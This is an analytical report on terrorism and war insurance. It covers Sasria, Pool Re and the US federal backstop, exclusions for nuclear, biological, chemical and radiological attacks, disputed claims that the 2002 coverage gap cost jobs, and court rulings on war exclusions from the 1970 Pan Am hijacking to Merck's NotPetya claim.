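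Some of the delay would have happened even with a larger fund, because thousands of burnt and looted premises had to be assessed at once. But that autumn, shopkeepers waiting to restock could not know whether the insurer would have enough money.

Sasria then raised its premiums, and its reinsurers charged it more. The Citizen's *Sasria still recovering from 2021 unrest, now looking out for climate risks* puts Sasria's loss from the riots at R24 billion and a recent yearly profit at R4.5 billion. At that rate, Sasria would need more than five years without another large riot to earn the loss back.

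### Paying before or after

Pool Re's members pay before an attack, while American commercial policyholders would pay afterwards through the recoupment surcharge. This difference would matter most in the first months after an attack, when Pool Re could draw first on its own fund and reinsurers but the US Treasury would have to raise its whole share at once.

Pools that charge premiums in advance still need the state. Pool Re had almost nothing in 1993, and Sasria needed state support when the riots came, even after collecting premiums for 42 years. A fund is smallest when it is new, and it may be empty if a second attack soon follows the first. Britain's loan terms and Sasria's higher premiums show that after a large enough loss, even these pools have to recover money or leave taxpayers with the bill.

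Steady fees do not prove that the price is right. Sasria's 13% loss ratio in March 2021 suggested that it was charging too much, but losses four months later showed that it had charged far too little. Pool Re has paid £634 million in 33 years, which could mean that its premiums were too high or that Britain was lucky, and the size of its fund does not show which.

The two methods also charge different people. Pool Re's fee falls on those who buy terrorism cover, so owners in risky places pay more, and insurers have a reason to keep risk that they can bear themselves. But the fee also gives customers a reason to refuse cover. An American firm pays the surcharge even if it refuses cover, so the surcharge does not discourage firms from buying it before an attack. That may be one reason take-up is so much higher in the United States than among small British firms, although the American figures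 include larger companies and insurers there must offer cover without waiting for customers to ask.

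## Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

Pool Re covers attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (NBCR) weapons. American insurers exclude these attacks from most property policies, even though the federal backstop would pay part of the claims if they covered them. Biological weapons spread a disease such as anthrax, and chemical weapons release a poison such as the nerve agent sarin. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

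### Losses on the scale of the industry's capital

The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) estimated insured losses from three hypothetical attacks on New York, with modelling help from AIR Worldwide.

| Line of insurance | Large NBCR attack | Medium NBCR attack | Truck bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | $483.7 billion | $313.2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Commercial property | $158.3 billion | $77.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
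| Group life | $82.0 billion | $37.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Homes | $38.7 billion | $10.3 billion | none |
| General liability | $14.4 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Motor | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion | none |
| Total | $778.1 billion | $446.5 billion | $11.8 billion |

The truck bomb would have cost American property and casualty insurers less than 3% of their surplus, which was $414.3 billion in September 2005. The large NBCR attack would have cost them $696 billion, not counting group life insurance, which is two-thirds more than their surplus. The Academy estimated that tax refunds would bring in at most about $45 billion. It put private terrorism reinsurance at perhaps $9 billion, much of which excluded NBCR attacks.

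Insurers' surplus has since passed $1 trillion, but consumer prices have risen by more than half since 2006, which would lift the $696 billion loss to about $1.1 trillion. A surplus roughly equal to the loss is still far from enough, because insurers do not pool their capital to pay claims. More than 90% of the property and casualty losses in the scenario fell in commercial lines, so many commercial insurers would fail, and the capital of home and car insurers elsewhere would not be available to cover the shortfall.

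Loss estimates vary widely with the details of the attack. In RMS scenarios that GAO reproduced in 2008, the estimated loss in New York was $34 billion for a sarin attack and $584 billion for a five-kiloton nuclear bomb. For anthrax, the estimated loss was $118 billion if the attackers released one kilogram and $501 billion if they released 75 kilograms.

### Why federal help has not persuaded insurers

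The size of these losses only partly explains the exclusion, because the federal Act caps insured losses at $100 billion a year and the Treasury would pay much of that. When GAO asked insurers in 2006 why they still refused to cover NBCR attacks, two large companies said they already carried the risk through workers' compensation in the cities most likely to be attacked and did not want to insure the buildings there as well. This reason is strongest for an insurer whose workers' compensation claims would stay below its deductible, because it would pay for the buildings in full. Once those claims had used up the deductible, the Treasury would pay most of each further dollar of claims.

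A more general obstacle is that contamination spreads. Limiting how much an insurer covers around each likely target works for truck bombs, but anthrax or fallout can drift far beyond the target. An insurer could stay within its limits on every block and still face claims from a whole city.

Nobody can say in advance how long it would take to clean a contaminated building, or when people would be willing to go back in. Officials would probably decide how clean a building must be only after the attack, and the cost of repairs and lost business would depend on their decision. Some illnesses, such as cancer, might appear years later, so an insurer could go a decade without knowing what an attack had cost it.

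Past attacks are of almost no help in setting a price. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars, but nobody died. Another cult killed 12 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. A price based on these cases would be tiny and unrelated to the scenarios above. Expert estimates of frequency are little better. For terrorist attacks in general, one modelling firm estimated 0.6 a year, while a large insurer assumed one every eight years, almost a fivefold difference.

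Most of the academics GAO interviewed in 2006 thought the possible size of the loss mattered more to insurers than the lack of a loss history. Several pointed out that insurers cover commercial satellites, which have a very short loss history, because the value at risk is known and engineers can document the safeguards. Florida hurricanes have a long loss history, yet insurers were leaving the state. Credit rating agencies also put pressure on insurers. An analyst at one agency told GAO that if it counted existing NBCR exposure, it might have to downgrade commercial insurers.

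### Old clauses for a new purpose

Property insurers rely on two exclusions that they wrote long before 2001. The nuclear hazard clause dates from the early decades of nuclear power and protects them from claims for reactor accidents. The pollution clause excludes losses from substances such as asbestos and pesticides, and insurers interpret it as excluding losses from chemical and biological weapons too.

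The federal Act leaves both clauses in force, because it requires terrorism cover only to match the rest of the policy. The same rule stops insurers from adding a clearer exclusion, such as one for anthrax attacks alone, because their first offer of terrorism cover would then no longer match the policy. ISO drafted an exclusion specifically for NBCR terrorism, and regulators in 51 of 54 jurisdictions approved it, but insurers could use it only if Congress weakened the Act or let it lapse.

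Courts might not apply the old nuclear and pollution exclusions to these attacks. New York's insurance department told GAO that it did not read "pollutants" in the standard wording to include biological and chemical attacks. One large insurer thought the pollution exclusion would not apply unless the attack itself counted as a polluting event, and another doubted that the nuclear exclusion was clear enough. If a court agreed with them, insurers would owe claims they had not charged for. According to the Academy, many policies before September 2001 also covered NBCR attacks without insurers intending it.

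Fire creates another gap in the exclusion. In 2008, GAO counted 16 states, including New York, California and Illinois, where property insurers had to cover fire after a terrorist attack, whatever caused the fire. A nuclear bomb destroys buildings by blast, which the nuclear clause excludes, and then starts fires, which these states require insurers to cover. Suppose a blast wrecks half of a $200 million tower and fire consumes the rest. The insurer might argue that it owed nothing because the blast alone had made the building worthless. The owner might claim $100 million or the full $200 million, and the evidence would have burned inside a radioactive zone. Homeowners and insurers went to court over a similar question about the cause of damage after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

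### The lines that must pay

Insurers still bear most of the risk despite the exclusion. Workers' compensation must cover these attacks too, including unlimited medical costs, and regulators generally do not allow group life insurers to exclude terrorism. These two lines account for $566 billion, or 73%, of the estimated loss in the Academy's scenario of a large attack on New York. Even if property insurers excluded such attacks from their cover for every building in the city, the industry's loss would exceed its 2005 surplus.

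By 2008, at least 37 jurisdictions let workers' compensation insurers add a charge covering all types of terrorism. The charge averaged one cent per $100 of payroll, so a firm with 1,000 employees and a $60 million payroll would pay $6,000 a year. If an attack killed or disabled all 1,000 at an illustrative average cost of $500,000 each, the claims would total $500 million. Over the long run, the firm's charges would equal its claims if such an attack happened about once every 83,000 years.

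The rate is usually the same across a state, so insurers cannot charge more for a crowded tower than for a rural workshop. Private insurers can decline to cover the tower, but most state-run funds must accept any employer, so they tend to end up with the worst concentrations of risk. New York's fund told GAO that it had bought no reinsurance because of the price and might need the state's help after a large attack. The state regulators' association disputed that rates were too low, noting a loss ratio of 61% in 2007. But there was no attack that year, so the ratio does not show that the charge would cover the losses from one.

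Group life insurers have no federal backstop. Their trade association thought that most large companies could pay their claims even if an attack killed a million insured people, but that smaller ones might fail.

### How much cover insurers sell

In a 2005 Treasury survey, about 35% of insurers reported writing some NBCR cover, compared with 91% for conventional terrorism. The 35% overstates supply because it includes any insurer that had sold even one policy against one kind of weapon. Fewer than 3% of policyholders had bought any. In a survey of corporate risk managers that GAO reported in 2008, fewer than 15% had NBCR cover, though only about one firm in ten replied. These surveys are almost two decades old, but insurers may still use the same exclusions.

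Many firms had not looked for NBCR cover because they did not think they were at risk, and those that had looked found little. A developer in Washington, DC, received a quote of five times its total property insurance bill. Mortgage lenders are a main reason that property owners buy conventional terrorism cover, but they did not ask for NBCR cover because they knew owners could not get it.

Some large owners obtained NBCR cover by setting up captive insurers, which count as insurers under the federal Act. A captive's deductible depends only on its own premiums, which can be small. Suppose a captive collects $1 million a year in premiums and insures its owner's tower for $500 million against NBCR attack. Under current terms its deductible would be $200,000, and after a certified attack large enough to meet the programme trigger, the Treasury would pay nearly $400 million. The owner would still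 have to find the other $100 million, so few firms can use this method. In GAO's 2008 interviews, 18% of 39 policyholders used it.

### Britain covers the buildings

Pool Re extended its cover to NBCR attacks after September 2001. Two researchers told GAO that the price of British terrorism cover doubled when it did.

In Britain, Pool Re pays for contaminated buildings and lost income but not for injuries, while American insurers must pay for injured workers but mostly not for buildings. If an attack on London did £100 billion of insured damage, insurers, reinsurers and Pool Re's fund could pay about £10.7 billion, leaving £89 billion to the Treasury. Most small British firms decline terrorism cover and would get nothing from the scheme.

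Still, private reinsurers include NBCR attacks in the £2.75 billion layer they sell to Britain's Pool Re, which is evidence against the claim that such attacks are uninsurable at any price. They can cover these attacks because their losses are capped at that amount, however far the contamination spreads.

### The proposal that Congress dropped

Macdonald (2010) reported that many people saw the lack of NBCR cover as the federal programme's greatest failing. Congress considered a remedy in 2005 and again in 2007, when the House passed a bill that would have required insurers to offer this cover. A buyer could have refused it, and the insurer could then have excluded NBCR attacks or sold separate cover on other terms.

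In return, the bill cut insurers' share of the loss. The deductible for NBCR attacks would have started at 3.5% of premiums instead of 20% and risen by half a percentage point a year. The federal share above it would have grown with the industry's total loss, from 85% below $10 billion to 95% above $60 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of covered premiums and $500 million of NBCR claims would have paid between $58 million and $105 million, compared with $245 million under the ordinary terms of the time. Insurers could also have put untaxed terrorism premiums into a Treasury fund to pay their share of future losses. The Senate did not adopt the requirement, and the final law left it out.

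Supporters argued that insurers would never offer NBCR cover voluntarily and that a lower limit on their losses would let them price it. In *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance* (2007), Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, added that insuring more firms might reduce total government spending, because Congress usually helps uninsured victims after a disaster. They found this held for smaller attacks, which they presumed to be more likely, but that the government could pay more after an extremely large one. They did not model the House bill's provision letting firms buy conventional cover alone. Few firms seemed to want NBCR cover, so many would probably have refused it, and the saving would have been smaller.

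Opponents warned that some insurers would stop selling commercial property insurance, especially in high-risk cities, and that even the reduced share of losses could be too much for small insurers. Others expected insurers to set prices so high that few would buy. Nobody tested these predictions, and insurers had an interest in making them. But the offer rule for conventional terrorism cover has not driven insurers away, and the bill would have left them a much smaller share of each loss than that rule does.

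In the Academy's scenario of a large attack on New York, workers' compensation claims alone would be almost five times the $100 billion cap. If the Treasury divided the money in proportion to claims, each claim would be paid about 21 cents on the dollar. Adding commercial property and liability claims would cut that to 15 cents. Unless Congress also raised the cap, requiring the cover would help building owners after the largest attacks partly by reducing payments to injured workers. The requirement would do the most good after a smaller attack, such as anthrax in a few buildings, because everyone could be paid in full.

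Some in the industry proposed instead that the government insure NBCR attacks entirely, charge premiums and pay insurers to handle the paperwork. The government would have no better basis for a price than insurers do, and its flood insurance programme, which has far better loss data, owed the Treasury more than $17 billion at the end of 2007. Insurers also had no staff trained to assess claims in contaminated areas. But they did not want a federal programme confined to these attacks, and Insurance Journal's *Insurers Reject Notion of TRIA Renewal for Nuclear-Biological Terrorism Risk Only* (2006) reported their disappointment at the suggestion. By the Academy's figures, the industry could pay for a truck bomb attack unaided, so insurers were defending federal help for some attacks they could afford while excluding property damage caused by attacks they could not.

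## Whether the gap in terrorism cover harmed the economy

Supporters of a federal backstop said in 2002 that the lack of terrorism cover was already causing job losses, even without another attack. They argued that developers without insurance could not borrow to build, which left construction workers without work. Lobbyists for the 2026 renewal still cite figures from that debate.

### The $15.5 billion survey

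The main figure came from the Real Estate Roundtable, a Washington group that lobbies for property owners and developers. In September 2002 it reported from a survey that missing cover had stalled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. About 30 firms, two-thirds of them owners or developers, replied to an August round of the same survey, according to ENR's *Survey Terrorism Insurance Woes Hamper $11.5 Billion in Real Estate Deals* (2002). They reported more than 200 transactions, worth $11.5 billion, that the lack of cover had cancelled or slowed. GlobeSt's *RER Says Development Losses Total $10.5B* (2002) gives a total $1 billion lower for what appears to be the same round.

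The survey had few respondents, and the Roundtable was campaigning for the Act, so firms with a stalled deal had the most reason to reply. The $15.5 billion total also combines delays with cancellations. More importantly, much of it was not construction. Respondents most often cited project financing, followed by purchases of buildings, and a building can keep its tenants when a sale falls through. The Roundtable's later slides described the whole total as construction projects. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* (2026) again calls the deals "real estate-related transactions".

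Of 28 respondents, 21 had obtained terrorism insurance in 2002, but they had difficulty with its price and terms. Terrorism cover accounted for an average of 40% of their premiums, and in about half the cases the insurer could cancel at 60 days' notice or less, which does not suit a lender who has committed money for years.

The Mortgage Bankers Association surveyed lenders in June 2002. The American Land Title Association's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002) reports that 25 firms attributed $3.7 billion of lost deals and $4.5 billion of delayed or repriced ones to the lack of affordable terrorism cover. Eleven of the 25 said the lack of cover had greatly affected their lending, and four said it had made no difference. GlobeSt's *Mortgage Bankers Assoc Lack of Terror Bill Costs $8.2B* (2002) adds that the weak economy was partly to blame.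 This survey and the survey of borrowers may have counted some of the same deals, so their totals cannot be added.

### 300,000 jobs and $4.5 billion of bonds

In October 2002 President Bush said that more than 300,000 jobs were on hold (White House 2002). Canadian Underwriter's *Bush Continues to Push for Terror Bill* quotes him deriving the number from the $15 billion of stalled projects. That is $50,000 a job, which looks like a rule of thumb. The White House's *WH Background Information* describes a developer who could not finance a $2 billion project that would have provided 16,000 jobs, or one for every $125,000. At that rate, $15 billion of projects would have provided 120,000 jobs.

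The August respondents reported that their $11.5 billion of stalled deals affected 1,520 jobs. They may have counted only some of the workers involved, since a $2 billion project clearly employs more than 1,520 people. But Bush's figure counts every stalled purchase as if it were a construction project, so it is almost certainly too high.

The Roundtable's slides also note that the rating agency Moody's downgraded $4.5 billion of commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the mortgages on offices, malls and similar buildings. Moody's had judged that bondholders were now more likely to lose money. The downgrade did not itself stop any construction, because the loans behind the bonds had already been made. It does show that investors now bore part of the risk that insurers had dropped, and they would probably want a higher return on the next loan. The $4.5 billion is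 the value of the bonds, so it does not indicate how much higher that return was or whether it deterred any borrower.

### What lenders required

Better evidence on lending comes from Hillman's GAO testimony of February 2002, which described individual deals. A bank would not finance a 30-storey apartment building in New York without terrorism cover, and the contractor, who typically hired 500 workers for such a job, could not find an insurer to provide it. Another lender refused a mortgage on an East Coast office building with a guaranteed income for 20 years. The owner had been paying $60,000 to insure it for $80 million, and the only insurer willing to cover terrorism wanted $800,000 for much less cover than the lender required. In a third case, the buyer who received the $6 million quotation mentioned earlier had budgeted $750,000 for all the building's insurance, and the sale fell through.

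GAO's sources spoke anonymously. They gave consistent reasons, but GAO could not verify each account, and it said the examples did not allow definitive conclusions about the economy. Of the six cases of blocked financing it described, only one, an apartment building, was new construction. The others were purchases, refinancing, or sales of existing loans to investors.

PropertyCasualty360's *Loans Don't Tell Full Story On Terrorism Risk* (2002) reports on a Federal Reserve survey in which about 75% of domestic banks required terrorism insurance on less than a tenth of their loans for high-profile properties. The six domestic banks that required it on more than nine-tenths held only about 8% of the country's commercial property loans. Most banks had little money in high-profile buildings. The survey results contradict the Roundtable's claim that banks would not lend without terrorism cover.

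The Federal Reserve surveyed only banks, but pension funds and bond investors also finance large buildings. One developer told GAO that it had borrowed from more than 30 lenders of all these kinds, and that every one had demanded terrorism cover. A lack of cover could therefore block a loan on a large city building, where the lender had a great deal of money at one address, but it probably made little difference to ordinary commercial lending.

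### How investors reacted to the Act

If the Act was about to release billions of dollars of stalled work, shares in builders, banks and property companies should have risen as it became more likely to pass. Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, tested this on 13 dates between October 2001 and the signing on 26 November 2002. For each company they calculated:

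abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × return on the whole market)

Here α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market, estimated from the previous 250 to 400 trading days. If a share with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero gains 0.2% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is −1%. The researchers added up these returns over 3, 11 and 21 days around each date and averaged them by industry. Because the same news reached every company at once, they estimated each industry's companies together to avoid treating one shared movement as independent evidence from each company.

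Most of the share price reactions were negative. In the 11 days around the Senate's passage of the Act, property and casualty insurers lost 2.95% relative to the market, life insurers 4.68%, and insurance agents and brokers 5.03%. Shares in transport firms and in real estate investment trusts, which own buildings on behalf of shareholders, also fell. Bank shares fell over the two longer periods. Utilities gained 2.39% in the five days up to the vote, then fell when Bush signed the Act. Builders showed no significant reaction. Shares in banks and real estate investment trusts had risen when negotiations over an earlier bill collapsed in December 2001.

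Brown and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in share prices. First, property insurers lost the right to refuse terrorism cover. Second, investors may have expected an open-ended rescue after another attack, like the one the airlines had received, whereas the Act provided only a limited programme. In that case, the fall could be good news for taxpayers. Third, free federal reinsurance may have prevented private reinsurers from returning with something better. The researchers accept that share prices do not directly measure economic welfare.

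The evidence that the Act did harm is weaker than the number of negative results suggests. Life insurers were meant to be a comparison group because the Act did not cover them, yet their shares fell further than those of property insurers. Brown and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors expected the Act to hurt insurance markets generally, but something unrelated may have pushed insurance shares down in that fortnight. The 11-day periods around the Senate vote and the signing also share seven trading days, so the second result partly repeats the first. The benchmark index gave every listed company equal weight, so if small companies outperformed large ones that month, the Act would appear to have lowered the share prices of the big banks in the sample even if it had no effect on them.

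Some dates also don't fit the pattern. Bank shares rose in June 2002 on news that favoured the Act and in October on news that threatened it. The construction sample, which matters most for the claims of 2002, had at most 28 companies. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that investors did not expect large gains for these industries. Its authors were not obviously hostile to federal help, since one worked for an insurer and another had argued for a temporary programme in *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Brown, Kroszner and Jenn, 2002).

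Building figures show no surge after the Act. Private construction employment fell during most of 2002 and had not recovered when Brown and colleagues wrote. Large banks' commercial construction loans stayed about level over the winter and fell in the second quarter of 2003. Brokers reported early that year that only 19% of small customers and 29% of large ones were buying terrorism cover, so most firms were evidently able to operate without it. However, most of the series end in 2003, less than a year after the Act was signed, and developers may need longer than that to restart large projects.

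### The forecast of 326,000 lost jobs

By 2004 the argument had turned to what would happen if the Act expired at the end of 2005. Hubbard and Deal (2004), in *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk*, forecast that within three years expiry would lower annual output by $53 billion (0.4%), household wealth by $512 billion and employment by 326,000, even without another attack. Hubbard had been Bush's chief economic adviser. Six industry bodies paid for the study: the Financial Services Roundtable, the Reinsurance Association of America, the rating body for workers' compensation and three insurers' associations.

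Hubbard and Deal assumed in their forecast that terrorism premiums would double. They took the $159 billion that businesses paid in the covered lines other than workers' compensation and assumed that 4.4% of it was for terrorism, the average share in a survey of property policies that included the cover. Doubling that amount added $6.9 billion, or $8.2 billion at 2006 levels.

Next, they compared the $8.2 billion with the value of all American commercial buildings, about $8.2 trillion, and concluded that the yearly cost of owning a building would rise from 8.8% of its value to 8.9%. Owners would then want about $107 billion less in buildings, once later premium rises were included. A fifth of the adjustment would take place each year, cutting construction by $18 billion in the first year. Household wealth would fall by $107 billion, and households would spend about 5 cents less for every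 dollar lost. More expensive workers' compensation insurance added $788 million to labour costs. They then used a commercial model of the economy to calculate the totals for output, wealth and jobs.

In Hubbard and Deal's model, the extra cost of about $9 billion a year led to a $53 billion loss of output, partly because they assumed that the Federal Reserve would not respond. They acknowledged that this might overstate the longer-term effect. The $9 billion also seems high. Terrorism premiums have since averaged only 1% to 2% of premiums in the covered lines, and doubling them would have added $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion at 2003 levels. But in early 2003, while prices were still adjusting to the Act, terrorism cover cost a median of 10.8% of the property premium. The model may also have understated the loss by leaving out the possibility that some owners would find no cover at any price.

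Another objection is that the forecast counts the higher premium as a cost but leaves out the benefit of the government no longer carrying the risk. Free federal cover puts that risk on taxpayers and on the policyholders who would pay surcharges after an attack.

Besides the model, Hubbard and Deal listed 11 examples of harm from 2002. One was Bush's figure of 300,000 jobs, taken from his speech, and many of the others came from a congressional study, the Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002). Seven examples describe organisations, such as a school district and an art museum, that lost cover or paid more for insurance, but do not mention an abandoned project. Congress renewed the Act in 2005, so the forecast was never tested.

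### What free cover does to precautions

Brown and colleagues argue that filling the gap with free reinsurance leads firms to spend too little on prevention.

If barriers at an office tower reduce the expected loss above the insurer's deductible by $100,000 a year, the insurer saves only $20,000 of that after the federal share, up from $10,000 under the Act's original terms. It therefore has no reason to offer the owner a discount larger than that. The surcharge after an attack does not restore the incentive, because well-protected firms pay it too. Below the deductible, the insurer still keeps the whole saving.

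Brown and colleagues did not measure whether insured owners hired fewer guards, so the size of this moral hazard is unknown. The effect may also not be harmful, if Lakdawalla and Zanjani are right that some protection only moves attacks to other buildings.

Brown and colleagues argue that the Act displaced private reinsurance, but Hubbard and Deal disagree. Hubbard and Deal interviewed more than 30 people in the insurance, lending and property businesses and found little interest in covering the largest losses even if the Act ended. Some interviewees benefited from the Act, but insurers' behaviour after September 2001 supports Hubbard and Deal on the very largest losses. Brown and colleagues have the stronger case for smaller losses, because no reinsurer can sell cover that the government provides free. They also point out that capital returned and prices eventually fell after Hurricane Andrew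 and the Northridge earthquake without a federal programme. They add that increases in commercial insurance prices were already slowing in the third quarter of 2002, before the Act.

### Twelve days without the programme

The Act's lapse from 31 December 2014 to 12 January 2015, which left insurers without a federal backstop, is probably a weak natural experiment because few policies were affected. Policies already in force generally kept their terms, unless they contained a clause that took effect when the programme expired. If renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about 3% of policies would have come up for renewal in those 12 days.

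Lenders nervous about the lapse could also wait. A loan delayed from the first week of January to the third would fall in the same month's figures and barely affect construction statistics. Developers and banks had reason to expect Congress to act, as it had twice before. If uncertainty did any harm, it was probably during the months of 2014 when nobody could be sure of renewal, so looking only at the dates of the lapse would miss it. The 2002 gap lasted far longer, but its effects are still hard to separate from everything else that happened that year.

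### Fear, recession and missing cover

Non-residential construction was 19% lower in February 2002 than a year earlier, and the White House linked the fall to insurance. But a recession had begun in March 2001. Office and factory construction had been falling since early that year, and construction employment had stopped growing months before any insurer excluded terrorism. Shop and health care construction held up considerably better, and the Roundtable's respondents reported far more trouble with offices than with shops. This pattern is equally consistent with a shortage of insurance for prominent office buildings and a shortage of tenants. Knowledge at Wharton's *In an Uncertain Economy, Real Estate Holds Its Ground* describes a market in which rents were too low to justify new building, so existing offices would absorb any new demand first.

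The five states that refused the standard terrorism exclusion were all among the 12 where the Roundtable's respondents reported stalled deals in August 2002. Refusing the exclusion did not prevent the problem, perhaps because large buyers could negotiate outside the regulations or because insurance was not the only obstacle. The comparison is inconclusive, since the five include the country's largest property markets, where more deals of every kind would stall.

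The effect of fear is harder to separate from that of the gap, because lenders and tenants grew nervous about the same towers that insurers did. Whether a lost sale counts as harm from the gap also depends on how great the danger was. The $6 million premium on a $300 million building would break even if terrorists destroyed the building once in 50 years. If that was a fair estimate, the building had become less valuable, and the failed sale reflected the danger, regardless of who bore the risk. If the true chance was one in 1,000 a year, a fair premium before costs was $300,000, and most of the other $5.7 million was due to the gap. Nobody could say in 2002 which estimate was closer.

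The gap also left firms exposed to an attack that did not come. Hillman warned that uninsured firms might go bankrupt and that the government would have to build a new system for paying claims. By Hubbard and Deal's figures, about 80% of the money that insurers and the federal disaster agency paid after ten large hurricanes came from insurers. For most of 2002, many firms had no insurance to pay for terrorism losses. This exposure was probably the gap's most serious effect, though it would not appear in construction and lending figures.

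The surveys and interviews suggest that missing cover probably delayed some large property deals and a few big-city building projects, but they don't support a stronger conclusion about the harm that supporters said was already happening. Even if the whole $15.5 billion had been new construction that never resumed, it would have been about 0.15% of a year's output in an economy of more than $10 trillion, half the 0.3% loss that Hubbard had claimed. Including firms outside the survey would raise the $15.5 billion, but much of it was purchases and temporary delays. Share prices give no sign of a large loss that the Act then reversed. The 2004 forecast started from an assumed price rise, so it is not evidence about what happened in 2002.

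## War exclusions, from bombing to state-backed cyber attacks

Insurers excluded war, another catastrophe they could not price, long before they excluded terrorism. Marine insurers at Lloyd's of London began excluding it from ordinary policies in the eighteenth century. Some insurers still covered war damage on land in the early 1930s, when bombers were making whole cities possible targets.

### The agreement of 1937

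British insurance companies were the first to stop covering war damage on land. In November 1936, the trade minister confirmed in Parliament that Lloyd's underwriters had followed them and would no longer cover it in the United Kingdom and Ireland (Hansard, 1936). *War Insurance* (Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, 1937), a cable from London to a New Zealand newspaper, reports that 300 companies of all nationalities joined the agreement not to cover such damage on 30 September 1937, after Japanese bombing raids. The companies argued that war damage was not a proper subject for insurance and that they could not estimate the premium.

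Fire insurers' long loss record came from peacetime fires, which mostly start independently. An air raid could burn thousands of insured houses in one night, and nobody knew how likely a war was. Maxted notes in *War in the 20th century and the impact on the insurance market* that insurers also came to see war damage as inevitable rather than accidental.

The state eventually took on the risk, as it later did with terrorism. In June 1939 the government still thought a general scheme to cover private property was impractical. After the Blitz began, it agreed to pay for war damage once the fighting ended. Insurers acted as its agents, issuing about 18 million policies and collecting more than £300 million in premiums. They also agreed not to undercut the government's rates, which stopped them from taking the safest properties and leaving the rest to the state.

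The London market adopted a standard war exclusion for land policies in 1938. The clause, quoted in Mapfre's *What does insurance cover during a war*, excludes any loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" events including war, invasion, hostilities "whether war be declared or not", civil war, rebellion, revolution, insurrection, and "military or usurped power", meaning the rule of an army or of rebels who have taken over government. It also excludes property that a government confiscates or destroys. The causal wording is broad, but every listed event involves a government or a group trying to become one.

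### A hijacking over London

On 6 September 1970 two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group, hijacked a Pan American Boeing 747 that had left Amsterdam 45 minutes earlier. Other members put explosives aboard in Beirut, and the group blew up the aircraft in Cairo after the passengers got out.

Pan American had "all risk" policies that covered any physical loss except from listed causes, including war, warlike operations, insurrection, riot and civil commotion. It had bought separate war policies in London with wording that matched the exclusions exactly, and the US government insured part of the war risk above them. The aircraft was worth $24.3 million. The London war insurers and the government would pay if the hijacking counted as war, but the all-risk insurers would pay everything if none of the exclusions applied.

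In *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against the all-risk insurers. Pan American had only to show that it had a policy and had lost the aircraft. The insurers then had the burden of proving that an exclusion applied. They had to show that their reading of the exclusion was the only reasonable one, because courts interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it.

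The court next asked what had caused the loss. The insurers had presented extensive evidence about conflict in the Middle East, but the court looked only at the nearest cause, two armed men diverting an aircraft. It defined war as hostilities between governments, or at least bodies that function as governments. The PFLP had roughly 600 to 1,200 members and did not govern anyone. The court read "warlike operations" slightly more broadly, but did not apply it to a political group that attacked civilians of an uninvolved country, far from any fighting, to gain publicity.

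The judges were also unsympathetic because the insurers had known about the danger. Hijackers had seized more than 200 commercial aircraft in the previous decade, and the PFLP had badly damaged another American airliner in 1969. Underwriters in London had already drafted an exclusion that named the unlawful seizure of an aircraft. In May 1970 a committee of the American insurers had concluded that their own war exclusions probably would not work against hijackings, but the insurers left the wording unchanged, for what they said were business reasons. The court suspected that they wanted to collect premiums for hijacking risks without covering the hijackings that most worried an international airline.

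Aviation insurers now use much more specific wording. The *War, Hi-Jacking and Other Perils Exclusion Clause (Aviation)* excludes acts for political or terrorist purposes, whether or not those responsible are agents of a state. Property insurers were slower to change. *Holiday Inns Inc v Aetna Ins Co*, a court opinion reproduced by PropertyCasualty360 (2022), concerns a Beirut hotel insured in March 1975, five months after the Pan American ruling. The policy's exclusion still listed war, civil war, insurrection and the like, and in 1983 the court refused to apply it to damage from street fighting between factions.

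### Why insurers paid after September 2001

Property policies had war exclusions on 11 September 2001, and President Bush called the attacks acts of war. The Pan American ruling is probably the main legal reason insurers paid anyway. Like the PFLP, al-Qaeda was not a government, and the ruling came from the federal appeals court for New York. To win in court, insurers would have had to prove that the hijackers were acting for the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan. They would also have had to explain why their policies still did not mention terrorism three decades after the PFLP hijackings.

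They also had commercial reasons to pay. An insurer that refused would have faced years of lawsuits from bereaved families and ruined businesses while its industry was asking Congress for a backstop. In 2019 another federal appeals court supported their legal judgment, holding that rockets fired by Hamas from Gaza did not trigger war exclusions because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign.

### Merck and the meaning of "hostile"

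The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 was probably the work of a government but involved no armed force, so it raised a question about war exclusions that the Pan American case had not. Hackers had broken into a Ukrainian company that made accounting software and hidden the malware in its updates. NotPetya scrambled victims' files and demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their data. It infected 10,000 computers at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

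Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion. It claimed under 26 all-risk property policies that together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly counted corrupted data and software as physical damage. Most of the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely responsible, but Merck disputed this.

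A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey did not decide who carried out the attack, because it thought the exclusion did not apply even if Russia was responsible. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The judges held that courts must read exclusions narrowly, and that this one required military action. They found that an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, which spread to its civilian customers, did not meet that requirement.

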